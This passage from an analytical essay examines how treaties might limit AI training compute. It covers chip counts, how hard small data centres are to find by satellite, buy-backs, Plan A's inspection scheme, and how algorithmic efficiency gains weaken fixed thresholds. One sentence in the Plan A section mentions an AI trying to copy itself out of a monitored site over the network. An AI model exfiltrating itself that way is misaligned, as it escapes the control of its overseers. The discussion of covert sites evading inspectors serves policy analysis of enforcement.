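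A ban at 10^24 FLOP is much harder to police than one at 10^27 FLOP. In a year, a secret project could break the lower limit with 80 H100s, which fit in a shipping container, while breaking the higher one would take 80,000, and a site that large is difficult to hide. A negotiator who doubts that inspectors can find small sites has a reason to prefer the higher limit, even if the lower one is safer in theory.

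The proposals differ less on clusters than on training. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 100 H100s, about six times the draft agreement's limit. Their limit on computing speed may also matter more than their ban on training. If the speed limit applies to whole clusters, the largest legal cluster would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, offers a different kind of proposal. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. The agreement caps how capable AI may become, and the two countries raise the cap together. Inspectors count chips because neither side could otherwise be sure that the other was keeping to the cap.

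*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, describes how the checks would work. Chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and fabs such as those of TSMC, Intel and SMIC, would ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would verify this. The two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and the planners estimate that this could find 98.5% of them. All these chips would go to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each side could audit for the other's benefit as well as its own. Auditors would install monitoring equipment there and check it for tampering.

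The essay puts the monitoring equipment one to two years away, which is at the optimistic end of the estimates. The AI Futures Project's list of unfinished work, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, includes a way to convert data centres so they can run models but not train them, parts of which are in progress. The scenario leaves about three years between the plan's publication and the agreement, so the schedule works if someone funds the development now, but probably not if governments wait for a deal.

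Plan A also makes the inspectors' work easier by making all AI research public, which the hashing scheme does not do. With no secret algorithms to protect, companies would have less reason to object to inspectors reading their code, though customers' conversations would still need protection. According to the essay, the slow connections at the sites would also mean that an AI trying to copy itself out over the network would need decades.

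The plan would leave most private computing alone. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper laptop or phone cannot contain one.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in great detail how to make chips visible but has no procedure for making decisions. The draft international agreement does have one. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Each council member has a veto, so either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction even if better algorithms had made the limit too loose.

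## What can be done about the chips already installed?

A ban on making AI chips would not switch off a single chip. It would stop additions to the installed base, meaning all the AI chips that already exist and still work, but their owners could go on training and running models with them. The size of the installed base follows a simple equation:

yearly change in working chips = production − retirements

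### How fast a frozen stock shrinks

If production stops and owners retire a constant share of their chips each year, then

share still working after t years = (1 − retirement rate)^t

If 10% of the remaining chips are retired each year, 53% of the original stock still works after six years and 48% after seven. At 20% a year the stock halves in about three years, and at 5% it takes more than thirteen.

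There is little evidence on how long AI chips last. In 2025 the large cloud companies depreciated their servers over five to six years. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's P100, a chip from 2016, until 2023, and the V100, from 2017, until 2025. But companies usually retire chips because better ones are on sale. Under a production ban there would be no better ones, so owners would presumably keep their chips until they broke.

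Chips seem to fail slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year, but some of those chips probably returned to work. An annual failure rate of 10% is therefore a reasonable guess for the stock of chips under a ban, though it may be too high. Nobody has run millions of AI chips for ten years, so the failure rate of older chips is unknown.

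Whether chips fail at a certain age or at random matters because most of the installed computing power is new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If chips tend to fail at a certain age, a frozen stock would shrink slowly for years and then lose most of its computing power quickly. For example, if every chip lasted exactly seven years, a stock frozen at the end of 2025 would keep at least two thirds of its computing power for six years and lose the rest in the seventh.

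Because of this growth, stopping production a year later can also mean waiting another decade for the stock to shrink to the same size. If 10% of chips are retired each year, a stock with no new chips takes more than ten years to fall to a third of its size. Even if production had stopped at the end of 2025, about 7 million H100-equivalents would still work in 2035. That would be enough for nearly 900 training runs a year of 10^26 FLOP each, and better algorithms would get more out of each run.

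### Who has the chips

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. They are probably counting in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's total in that unit for the end of 2025 is also about 20 million. Epoch AI could name the companies that own 15.7 million of them, or 78%. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

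It is possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images for the largest AI data centres, and the sites it identified hold about 3 million chips, only 15% of the total. A search that included smaller sites would find more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that sales data do not give locations either, because sellers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The final owner may install the chips in another country or rent them to somebody else. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own few of the chips they use.

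The total is already out of date. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At these rates, 20.2 million would become 67 million or 50 million, respectively, by the end of 2026. The lower figure looks more likely because Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents, and the next large addition, Google's TPUs, was 2 million in the third quarter, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

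Epoch AI's ownership figures also leave out smuggling. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all AI computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Smuggled chips are a particular problem for a treaty because the seller's records show them with a customer who no longer has them.

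### What a search can find

Inspectors have to search for any chips the records miss, and their chances of finding them depend mainly on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors can reliably use satellites to find data centres that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, unless somebody has hidden them. The main clue is the cooling equipment, because a site of this size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

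The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel. An installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing on the outside to distinguish it. The table shows that the number of candidates also rises as installations get smaller. Its last column assumes 40% utilisation at 16-bit speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Can satellites find it? | Data centres of at least this power worldwide | FLOP in a year |
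|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes; hiding it would be difficult | No estimate | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Yes, unless somebody hides it | 335 to 1,325 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less reliably | 1,325 to 30,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 10,000 to 30,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Satellites would often miss a site with 1,000 H100s, which in a year could do a training run more than ten times the size at which the draft international agreement's ban starts. Satellites suit two of the other proposals much better, because those bans start at 10^27 FLOP and the smallest site that satellites reliably find would fall well short of that in a year.

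The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the computing power of a 10-megawatt site is increasing. A site full of GB200s, which do more calculations per watt than H100s, holds well over 10,000 H100-equivalents.

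Other methods need more cooperation. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays constant day and night, but only if the utility shares them. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, and the US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, so inspectors would have many sites to rule out. Aircraft can take closer pictures than satellites, but a country can refuse to let them into its airspace. Whistleblowers could in principle expose a site of any size, though a small one has fewer employees who might talk.

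Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident when an owner is trying to hide a site. They can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they say they are very uncertain about what such an owner could achieve.

### Could governments locate 98.5% of the chips?

The planners at the AI Futures Project are more optimistic. They estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A. Epoch AI has placed just 15% in known sites, but it had only public information, whereas the two governments would have the chip companies' full sales records.

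Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that further tracing could account for most of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not match to a named company. They think about a million would remain unaccounted for, or 5% of the total, compared with 1.5% under Plan A. The 1.5% seems ambitious because it comes to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. The median estimate of 660,000 is 3.3% of the world's stock. China's government could presumably find many of the smuggled chips, since companies there use them to earn money. Accounting for 98.5% of all chips therefore depends on China's help in finding those that are hardest to trace through other countries' records.

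Even 300,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, four times the highest threshold among the proposed bans. The stock will likely be 50 million at the end of 2026, and 1.5% of that is 750,000.

*Introducing Plan A* accepts that the missing chips could be dangerous. It calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and it aims for the agreement to have achieved its purpose before then. The plan therefore relies on a covert project being slow rather than unable to exceed a threshold, so it depends on an accurate forecast of how fast a small project could move.

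### The quarrel over old plutonium

Nuclear diplomats have argued for three decades about whether a limit on production should also cover what already exists. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India wanted the treaty to cover only future production. Pakistan objected that this would make India's larger stock a permanent advantage, and wanted the treaty to cover existing material too.

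In 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon found wording that let the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agree to negotiate a treaty on fissile material. It left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks, so any state could raise them during the talks. Because the conference decides by consensus, Pakistan was able to block the talks from 2009, and there is still no treaty.

A ban on production alone would leave plutonium stocks almost unchanged, because the main type used in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A similar ban on chips would probably halve the stock within a decade. But everyone's chips would wear out at roughly the same rate, so whoever was ahead at the start would stay ahead. Chinese companies' known chips and the median estimate for smuggled ones together make up about 9% of the world's computing power, so China would have much the same reason as Pakistan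 to insist that a treaty cover existing stocks.

The nuclear record also gives an idea of how accurately a country can account for an old stock. In 1996 the United States published a history of its plutonium. It had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes, of which it listed 2.8 tonnes (2.5%) as "inventory differences", or gaps between its books and its measurements. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the gap was enough for about 350 bombs. Much of it was probably material stuck in pipes or errors in early production estimates rather than theft.

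Chips should be easier to account for than the plutonium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. But the plutonium had always been kept in guarded government facilities, while AI chips have passed through resellers and commercial buyers in many countries. A claim that two rival governments could do better than 2.5% on their first attempt needs strong evidence.

Some compromise proposals for the fissile-material treaty would put civilian stocks, and whatever a state declares to be surplus, under inspection but leave material for weapons alone. A chip treaty could similarly exempt military data centres. The exemption would make it easier for governments to sign, but any government that wanted to cheat could do so in data centres that it could legally keep closed to inspectors.

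### Declare, buy back or destroy

If a treaty does cover existing chips, the cheapest measure is to make owners declare them. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Declarations from these five companies would cover about 14 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could then compare all the declarations with the sellers' records:

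unexplained chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips certified as destroyed

The result would show inspectors roughly how many chips to look for, but not where. A 1% error in the sales figures would shift the estimate by 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Moving the declared chips into monitored sites would make the search simpler, because any large cluster found elsewhere would be a violation. Otherwise, an inspector who finds a cluster in a university basement has to work out whether it is on the register and what it has been used for. The burden would fall mostly on small owners, who would have to give up physical control of their chips.

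A buy-back may be more practical for small owners. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 3.36 million H100-equivalents owned by smaller and unknown owners would cost about $105 billion, and the world's stock would cost more than $600 billion. The cost might be lower because newer chips provide computing power more cheaply, but a production ban would push second-hand prices up. Governments would do well to set their price before announcing the ban. If they also promised not to ask where a chip came from, a buy-back could bring in smuggled chips that their owners would be afraid to declare. A buy-back would not work on a government that wanted to keep its chips.

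A buy-back has worked for fissile material. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads. Russia diluted it into power-station fuel, which supplied about a tenth of American electricity for years before deliveries ended in 2013. Both sides gained because Russia needed money and the material had a peaceful use.

Destruction is the only one of these measures whose effect would outlast the agreement. A country could put monitored chips back to forbidden work once the inspectors leave, but if it had destroyed its chips, it would have to make new ones. Destruction also increases the advantage of cheating, however. If 1.5% of the world's chips were hidden and the parties destroyed 90% of the rest, the hidden chips would make up about 13% of the world's remaining computing power.

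This is a good reason to keep declared chips working, at least until inspectors are confident that few are missing. Plan A keeps them working. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage either side from abandoning the deal and racing ahead with its chips. The arrangement, modeled on nuclear deterrence, would let each side destroy the other's chips.

### Moving chips to other work

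The remaining option is to leave the chips where they are and change what they are used for, which is the closest equivalent to diluting the uranium. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed that AI companies do this by moving compute from capabilities research to serving customers.

When the company in the example cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. No chip has to move, and the company can earn money from the compute it no longer uses for research. Before the change, another 2% also serves customers, but the company trains on the results. Programs that watch for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

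The company would publish a breakdown like this perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from the research it had classified as not improving capabilities, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of the compute in that category were actually going to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, though readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

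Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to get around it. They worry most about compute that a company leaves out of its records and capabilities research labeled as something else. They also mention that staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. They argue that further auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 19% for capabilities research might really be using 25%. That is about a third more than it reported, but still far below the original 64%.

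To deter false reports, they would first include the figures in the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires of large developers. Later they would move the figures to financial reports or another channel with real legal liability. These penalties could work on companies, but no regulator could impose them on a government with a covert project. The plan also covers only the companies that take part, and Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories.

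The proposal limits only the share of compute used for research, though, so research compute can still grow as the total grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. A company that grew at that rate after cutting research from 64% to 19% of its compute would regain its original research compute in less than eleven months. If chip production had also stopped, the company could grow this way only by buying or renting chips from others. Otherwise, after the initial 70% drop, its research compute would keep shrinking as its chips wore out.

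## How quickly do efficiency gains weaken a chip limit?

If chip production stopped, the installed base would shrink by perhaps 10% a year. Researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, unless the limit slowed their work too. How long a chip limit stays useful depends mostly on how fast those gains come, and estimates differ widely.

### How researchers measure efficiency

To measure the growth of algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a level of performance and compare how much training compute developers needed to reach it in different years:

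yearly gain = (compute needed at first ÷ compute needed later)^(1 ÷ years between)

Heim and Pilz give the example of training an image-recognition program to classify 93% of the pictures in a standard test correctly, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, the cost falls fourfold over that period. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, it falls another fortyfold. Together these give a 160-fold fall, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

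Epoch AI's older estimate was that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates about threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The error bars on the pretraining estimates it collects run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

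The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, points out that Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models of a given quality, not of training them. It attributes most of the fall in that cost to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Threefold a year may still be about right for training, but the Gundlach study is not direct evidence for it.

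Ho and colleagues estimated training efficiency with a method that, as Epoch AI describes it, places models on a single scale of ability and then estimates how much of the improvement came from more training compute and how much from better software. The result depends on which models are in the dataset. If one company used a huge amount of compute to make up for mediocre algorithms, the next company to reach the same level will seem to have made a great leap in efficiency. Data is also limited because companies rarely publish their training compute. One method fits a line to the few models that reached a given score, and it has occasionally produced absurd estimates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models can use more of the data but require assumptions. The newsletter essayist once assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill calculated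 in response that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower.

The choice of performance measure also matters, because pretraining loss leaves out the gains from RL. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports almost no progress in pretraining loss from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the score on Anthropic's index of ability rose from 130 to 140.

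The hardest problem is scale-dependent innovation, meaning algorithmic improvements whose benefit grows with the compute used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. In real experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that scale is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments.

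Efficiency estimates that span a period of rapid scaling may exaggerate how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, which is the rate that matters for a chip limit. If developers had only trained larger Transformers after 2018, without improving the design, a comparison with the older design would still have shown efficiency rising every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from core training methods since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and one later correction to how developers balanced model size against data, at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, though its author admits to not being an expert. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, which would keep the distortion in their own figures small.

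The hobby project nanochat provides a rough check. Its model matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. According to the February essay, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, which leaves a factor of about 100 for algorithms, software and data, or 1.9-fold a year. But nanochat's model is very small, and large models have gained much from later training. Threefold and sixfold a year are reasonable middle values, but a treaty's drafters should not be surprised by twofold or tenfold.

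### Anthropic's 10^26 disclosure

In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). On 4 December 2026, Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, still took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

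Doing such a run in a year would take only 8,000 H100s, or about one in 6,000 of the 50 million H100-equivalents that probably exist at the end of 2026.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls the disclosure "really bad news" for frameworks that rely on verifying compute, and notes that the 10^26 figure includes RL. Plan A would publish all algorithmic research on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use it dangerously. If frontier training needs fewer chips than Plan A's planners thought, a covert project could use the published methods sooner, shortening the delay the plan is meant to create.

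Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, reads Kaplan's statement more narrowly. It covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more compute. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient. Matching it today would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. *my picture of the present in ai* includes a higher estimate for Mythos, about 10^27 FLOP. That estimate is based on the chips Anthropic probably had, so it is closer to what the company could have used than to what it did use, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates is a reason to doubt it.

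Nesov's correction adds less time than it might seem to. If the most dangerous models need three times as much compute as the disclosure suggests, threefold yearly efficiency gains cancel the difference in one year, and sixfold yearly gains cancel it in about seven months. Even a tenfold difference lasts only 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster.

A better argument for chip limits is that the final training run is a small part of what a company spends. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At the $3 per H100-hour that nanochat's bill implies, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million, or half a percent of Anthropic's annual spending at that quarter's rate. The rest pays for serving customers and for the experiments and other work needed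 to find a good training method. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A covert project would therefore need far more than 8,000 H100s if it had to rediscover Anthropic's methods, but not if it could steal those methods or read them in the public research that Plan A calls for.

Google DeepMind gave compute more of the credit in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. This doesn't directly contradict Kaplan, who was describing several years of progress, whereas Google was explaining why one model beat the trend. Steady algorithmic gains could be part of that trend. But Google's explanation suggests that a developer with more chips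 can still pull ahead, so a limit on chips would hold back the leaders even if it did little to stop others from reaching the leaders' current level.

### From 10,000 chips to 100

Take a capability that requires 10,000 H100s running for a year, or about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is slightly more than most of the 2026 Claude models took. If efficiency grows at a constant rate,

chips needed after t years = 10,000 ÷ (yearly gain)^t

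If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 100 H100s are enough for the project after about 2.6 years, compared with 4.2 years at threefold. By then, the project has shrunk from a site that satellites can usually detect to a shipping container that they can't. The last column of the table shows when the project would fit within the 16 H100s that the draft international agreement leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly gain | Basis for the rate | Compute needed halves every | Years until 100 H100s are enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
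|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Core training methods only | 32 months | 17.6 | 24.5 |
| 2-fold | Low end of the newsletter essay's range | 12 months | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 7.6 months | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 months | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10-fold | The newsletter essay's best guess | 3.6 months | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 50-fold | High end of the essay's range | 2.1 months | 1.2 | 1.6 |

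The calculation assumes that efficiency gains help large and small projects equally. Scale-dependent innovations help small projects less, so the fall from 100 chips to 16 may take longer than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that a hardware limit would not slow the gains, though it might.

Efficiency also outpaces the wearing out of chips. If production has stopped and owners lose a constant share of their chips each year,

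effective compute after t years = starting stock × [(1 − retirement rate) × yearly gain]^t

If 10% of chips are retired each year and algorithmic efficiency triples annually, effective compute grows by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7-fold a year. After five years, only 59% of the chips still work, but better algorithms have raised effective compute to 143 times its original level. To keep effective compute constant, the world would have to lose two thirds of its chips every year, or 83% if the annual efficiency gain were sixfold. Even the 30% annual gain from core training methods would more than offset a 10% loss of chips.

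A production ban still slows the growth of effective compute. If efficiency triples each year and the chip stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would have grown 7.5-fold a year without the ban. The ban lengthens its doubling time from about four months to about eight.

### The enforcement breaking point

A treaty is in danger when projects become too small for its inspectors to control. Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the threshold, in FLOP or a similar unit, at which a policy stops being effective. Each policy has its own breaking point, so some parts of a treaty can keep working after others have failed.

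Monitoring of declared sites is the part of a chip limit that efficiency gains weaken least, because inspectors check each chip individually, and a chip is no harder to check when a violation takes less compute. Enforcement does become more expensive, since more owners become capable of breaking the rules. The rules also have to stay limited to AI chips, because many older and general-purpose chips lack the security features that some checks rely on. External devices might fill that gap, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether the devices would work in every case.

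Tracking new chips also keeps working, although stealing a few in transit becomes more useful when a few are enough. Efficiency gains eventually weaken controls on fabs, but they make the search for hidden data centres fail first, because a covert fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

How long the search remains effective follows from the same arithmetic:

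years left = log(compute needed today ÷ breaking point) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The smallest site that satellites reliably find can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, the level at which two of the proposed bans start, satellites would remain adequate for 1.9 years if training efficiency triples each year, or 1.2 years if it increases sixfold each year. If the model takes 10^26 FLOP, a site just large enough to train it in a year is already too small for satellites to find reliably.

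Any chips the first search misses also become more dangerous with time. Suppose inspectors fail to find a site with 1,000 H100s when the treaty begins. Four years later, about 656 of the chips still work. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, those chips can do as much as 53,000 H100s could at the start. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, they can do as much as 850,000 could. The owner has acquired no new chips, so even perfect tracking of new production would not reveal the site. The owner does need the better algorithms, so it matters whether other developers publish them.

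### More actors, and a moving frontier

Heim and Pilz distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields better performance over time, which lets the largest investors move further ahead. Their model includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms, but better algorithms alone can produce either effect.

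For example, suppose one developer has 100 times as many chips as another and both use the same algorithms. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's present effective compute in 2.6 years. By then the larger developer's effective compute has also grown 100-fold, so it still has 100 times as much. Small groups can therefore become dangerous without catching up with the leaders.

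Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before others can reproduce a new capability. During this period, leading developers can warn governments and build defences, for instance by finding weaknesses in software before attackers have models that can exploit them. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biotechnology.

Their model assumes that everybody benefits equally from better methods and that each actor's investment stays constant. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending faster and kept some methods secret, which widens their lead. Published model weights narrow the lead by letting smaller groups skip the cost of training. A lead also matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further investment in them brings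 little advantage.

A treaty that freezes the abilities of declared models stops the leaders from moving ahead but does not stop a hidden project from catching up, so after a few years the defenders may have no better models than the attacker. Plan A partly avoids this by raising its cap on capability as safety improves. The draft international agreement relies instead on preventing the hidden project from training at all, so it has a greater need for a threshold that is adjusted as algorithms improve.

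### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient:

threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ (yearly cut)^t

If the limit falls as fast as efficiency improves, the most capable model a declared project may train stays about the same. A schedule of cuts written into the treaty would also avoid the veto in the draft agreement's Executive Council, because the limit would fall automatically unless members agreed to stop it.

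Today's laws provide for reviews of their compute thresholds instead of automatic cuts. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and RL, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore fall outside its definition of a frontier model. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. But Orrick links this review to the concern that growing compute will bring too many developers under the law, which would be a reason to raise the threshold rather than lower it.

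Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a lower threshold for US law, 10^25 FLOP. It covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It recommends an annual review and acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense. The financial test exempts small firms, which is reasonable in a law about testing and disclosure, but in a treaty against covert projects it would exempt the developers that efficiency gains make dangerous.

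*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay, argues that a compute threshold fails whether regulators raise it or leave it fixed. If they raise it to follow the largest models, smaller developers soon match those models' abilities while staying below it. If they leave it fixed, falling compute prices make more and more of the industry subject to it. Lowering the threshold would cover the smaller developers but make the burden on the industry grow faster.

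Cutting the draft agreement's approval threshold to keep up with efficiency gains would affect ordinary users within a few years. If the parties cut the threshold of 10^22 FLOP threefold every year, it would reach 10^20 after 4.2 years, and anyone who trained a model on one H100 for three days would need permission. Nanochat's $73 training run took eight H100s for three hours, which at 40% utilisation is about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. It would need approval after about five years of threefold cuts, or three years of sixfold ones. Universities and small companies would be affected much earlier. The parties could exempt harmless kinds of model, as the draft already does for medicine and self-driving cars, but inspectors would then have to verify what each small run was for.

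The limit on clusters, a cap of 16 H100s, would fall below a single H100 even sooner: after two and a half years if it were cut threefold each year, or about a year and a half if it were cut sixfold. Every AI chip of that class would then have to be in a monitored site. Further cuts would bring in weaker chips and eventually the graphics cards in gaming computers, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Plan A could therefore leave laptops and phones alone only while its limit stayed near the level of an H100.

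A schedule for lowering the threshold also has to predict how fast efficiency will improve. If the parties cut the threshold threefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold a year, the limit will be 32 times too loose after five years. If they cut it sixfold and efficiency grows threefold, it will be 32 times too strict. The newsletter essay's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year implies a total gain of between 8-fold and 125,000-fold over just three years. Cuts based on progress in the largest models would also be too steep for small runs if much of that progress came from innovations that help more at larger scales.

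A safer treaty would include a modest automatic cut to the threshold and correct that cut with yearly, though imperfect, measurements of declared models. A lower threshold also cannot stop people from combining public models. The 2024 essay describes a technique from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merges existing models into a better one with very little compute.

A lower threshold gives inspectors the authority to close a small site once they know about it, for example from a record or a whistleblower, but it doesn't help them find the site. If a ban starts at 10^27 FLOP and the threshold falls to match efficiency gains, after one to two years it will cover projects too small for satellites to detect reliably. From then on, the treaty would forbid some projects that its inspectors might not be able to find.

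## Would limiting hardware also slow progress in algorithms?

If algorithms keep becoming more efficient at their recent pace, a fixed chip limit would stop being effective within a few years. But researchers made those gains while their supply of chips was growing fast, and a limit would end that growth. This would slow the gains only if researchers need a lot of compute to find new training methods or to benefit from them.

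Researchers measure what a method is worth by its compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new one

Both models have to reach the same performance. A scale-dependent innovation produces a larger gain in larger training runs, so a cap on training compute also limits that gain.

### Most measured gains grew with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the algorithmic progress made from 2012 to 2023, which an earlier analysis had estimated at about 22,000-fold. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time and measure how much compute the model then needs to reach the same prediction error. In small Transformers, most components each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also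 overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A modern Transformer and one without the main improvements made since 2017 improved with extra compute at nearly the same rate, so the benefit of those improvements hardly depends on scale. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did grow with compute, and extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. An earlier version of the paper estimated 91-fold, which gives some idea of how much the extrapolated figure can change.

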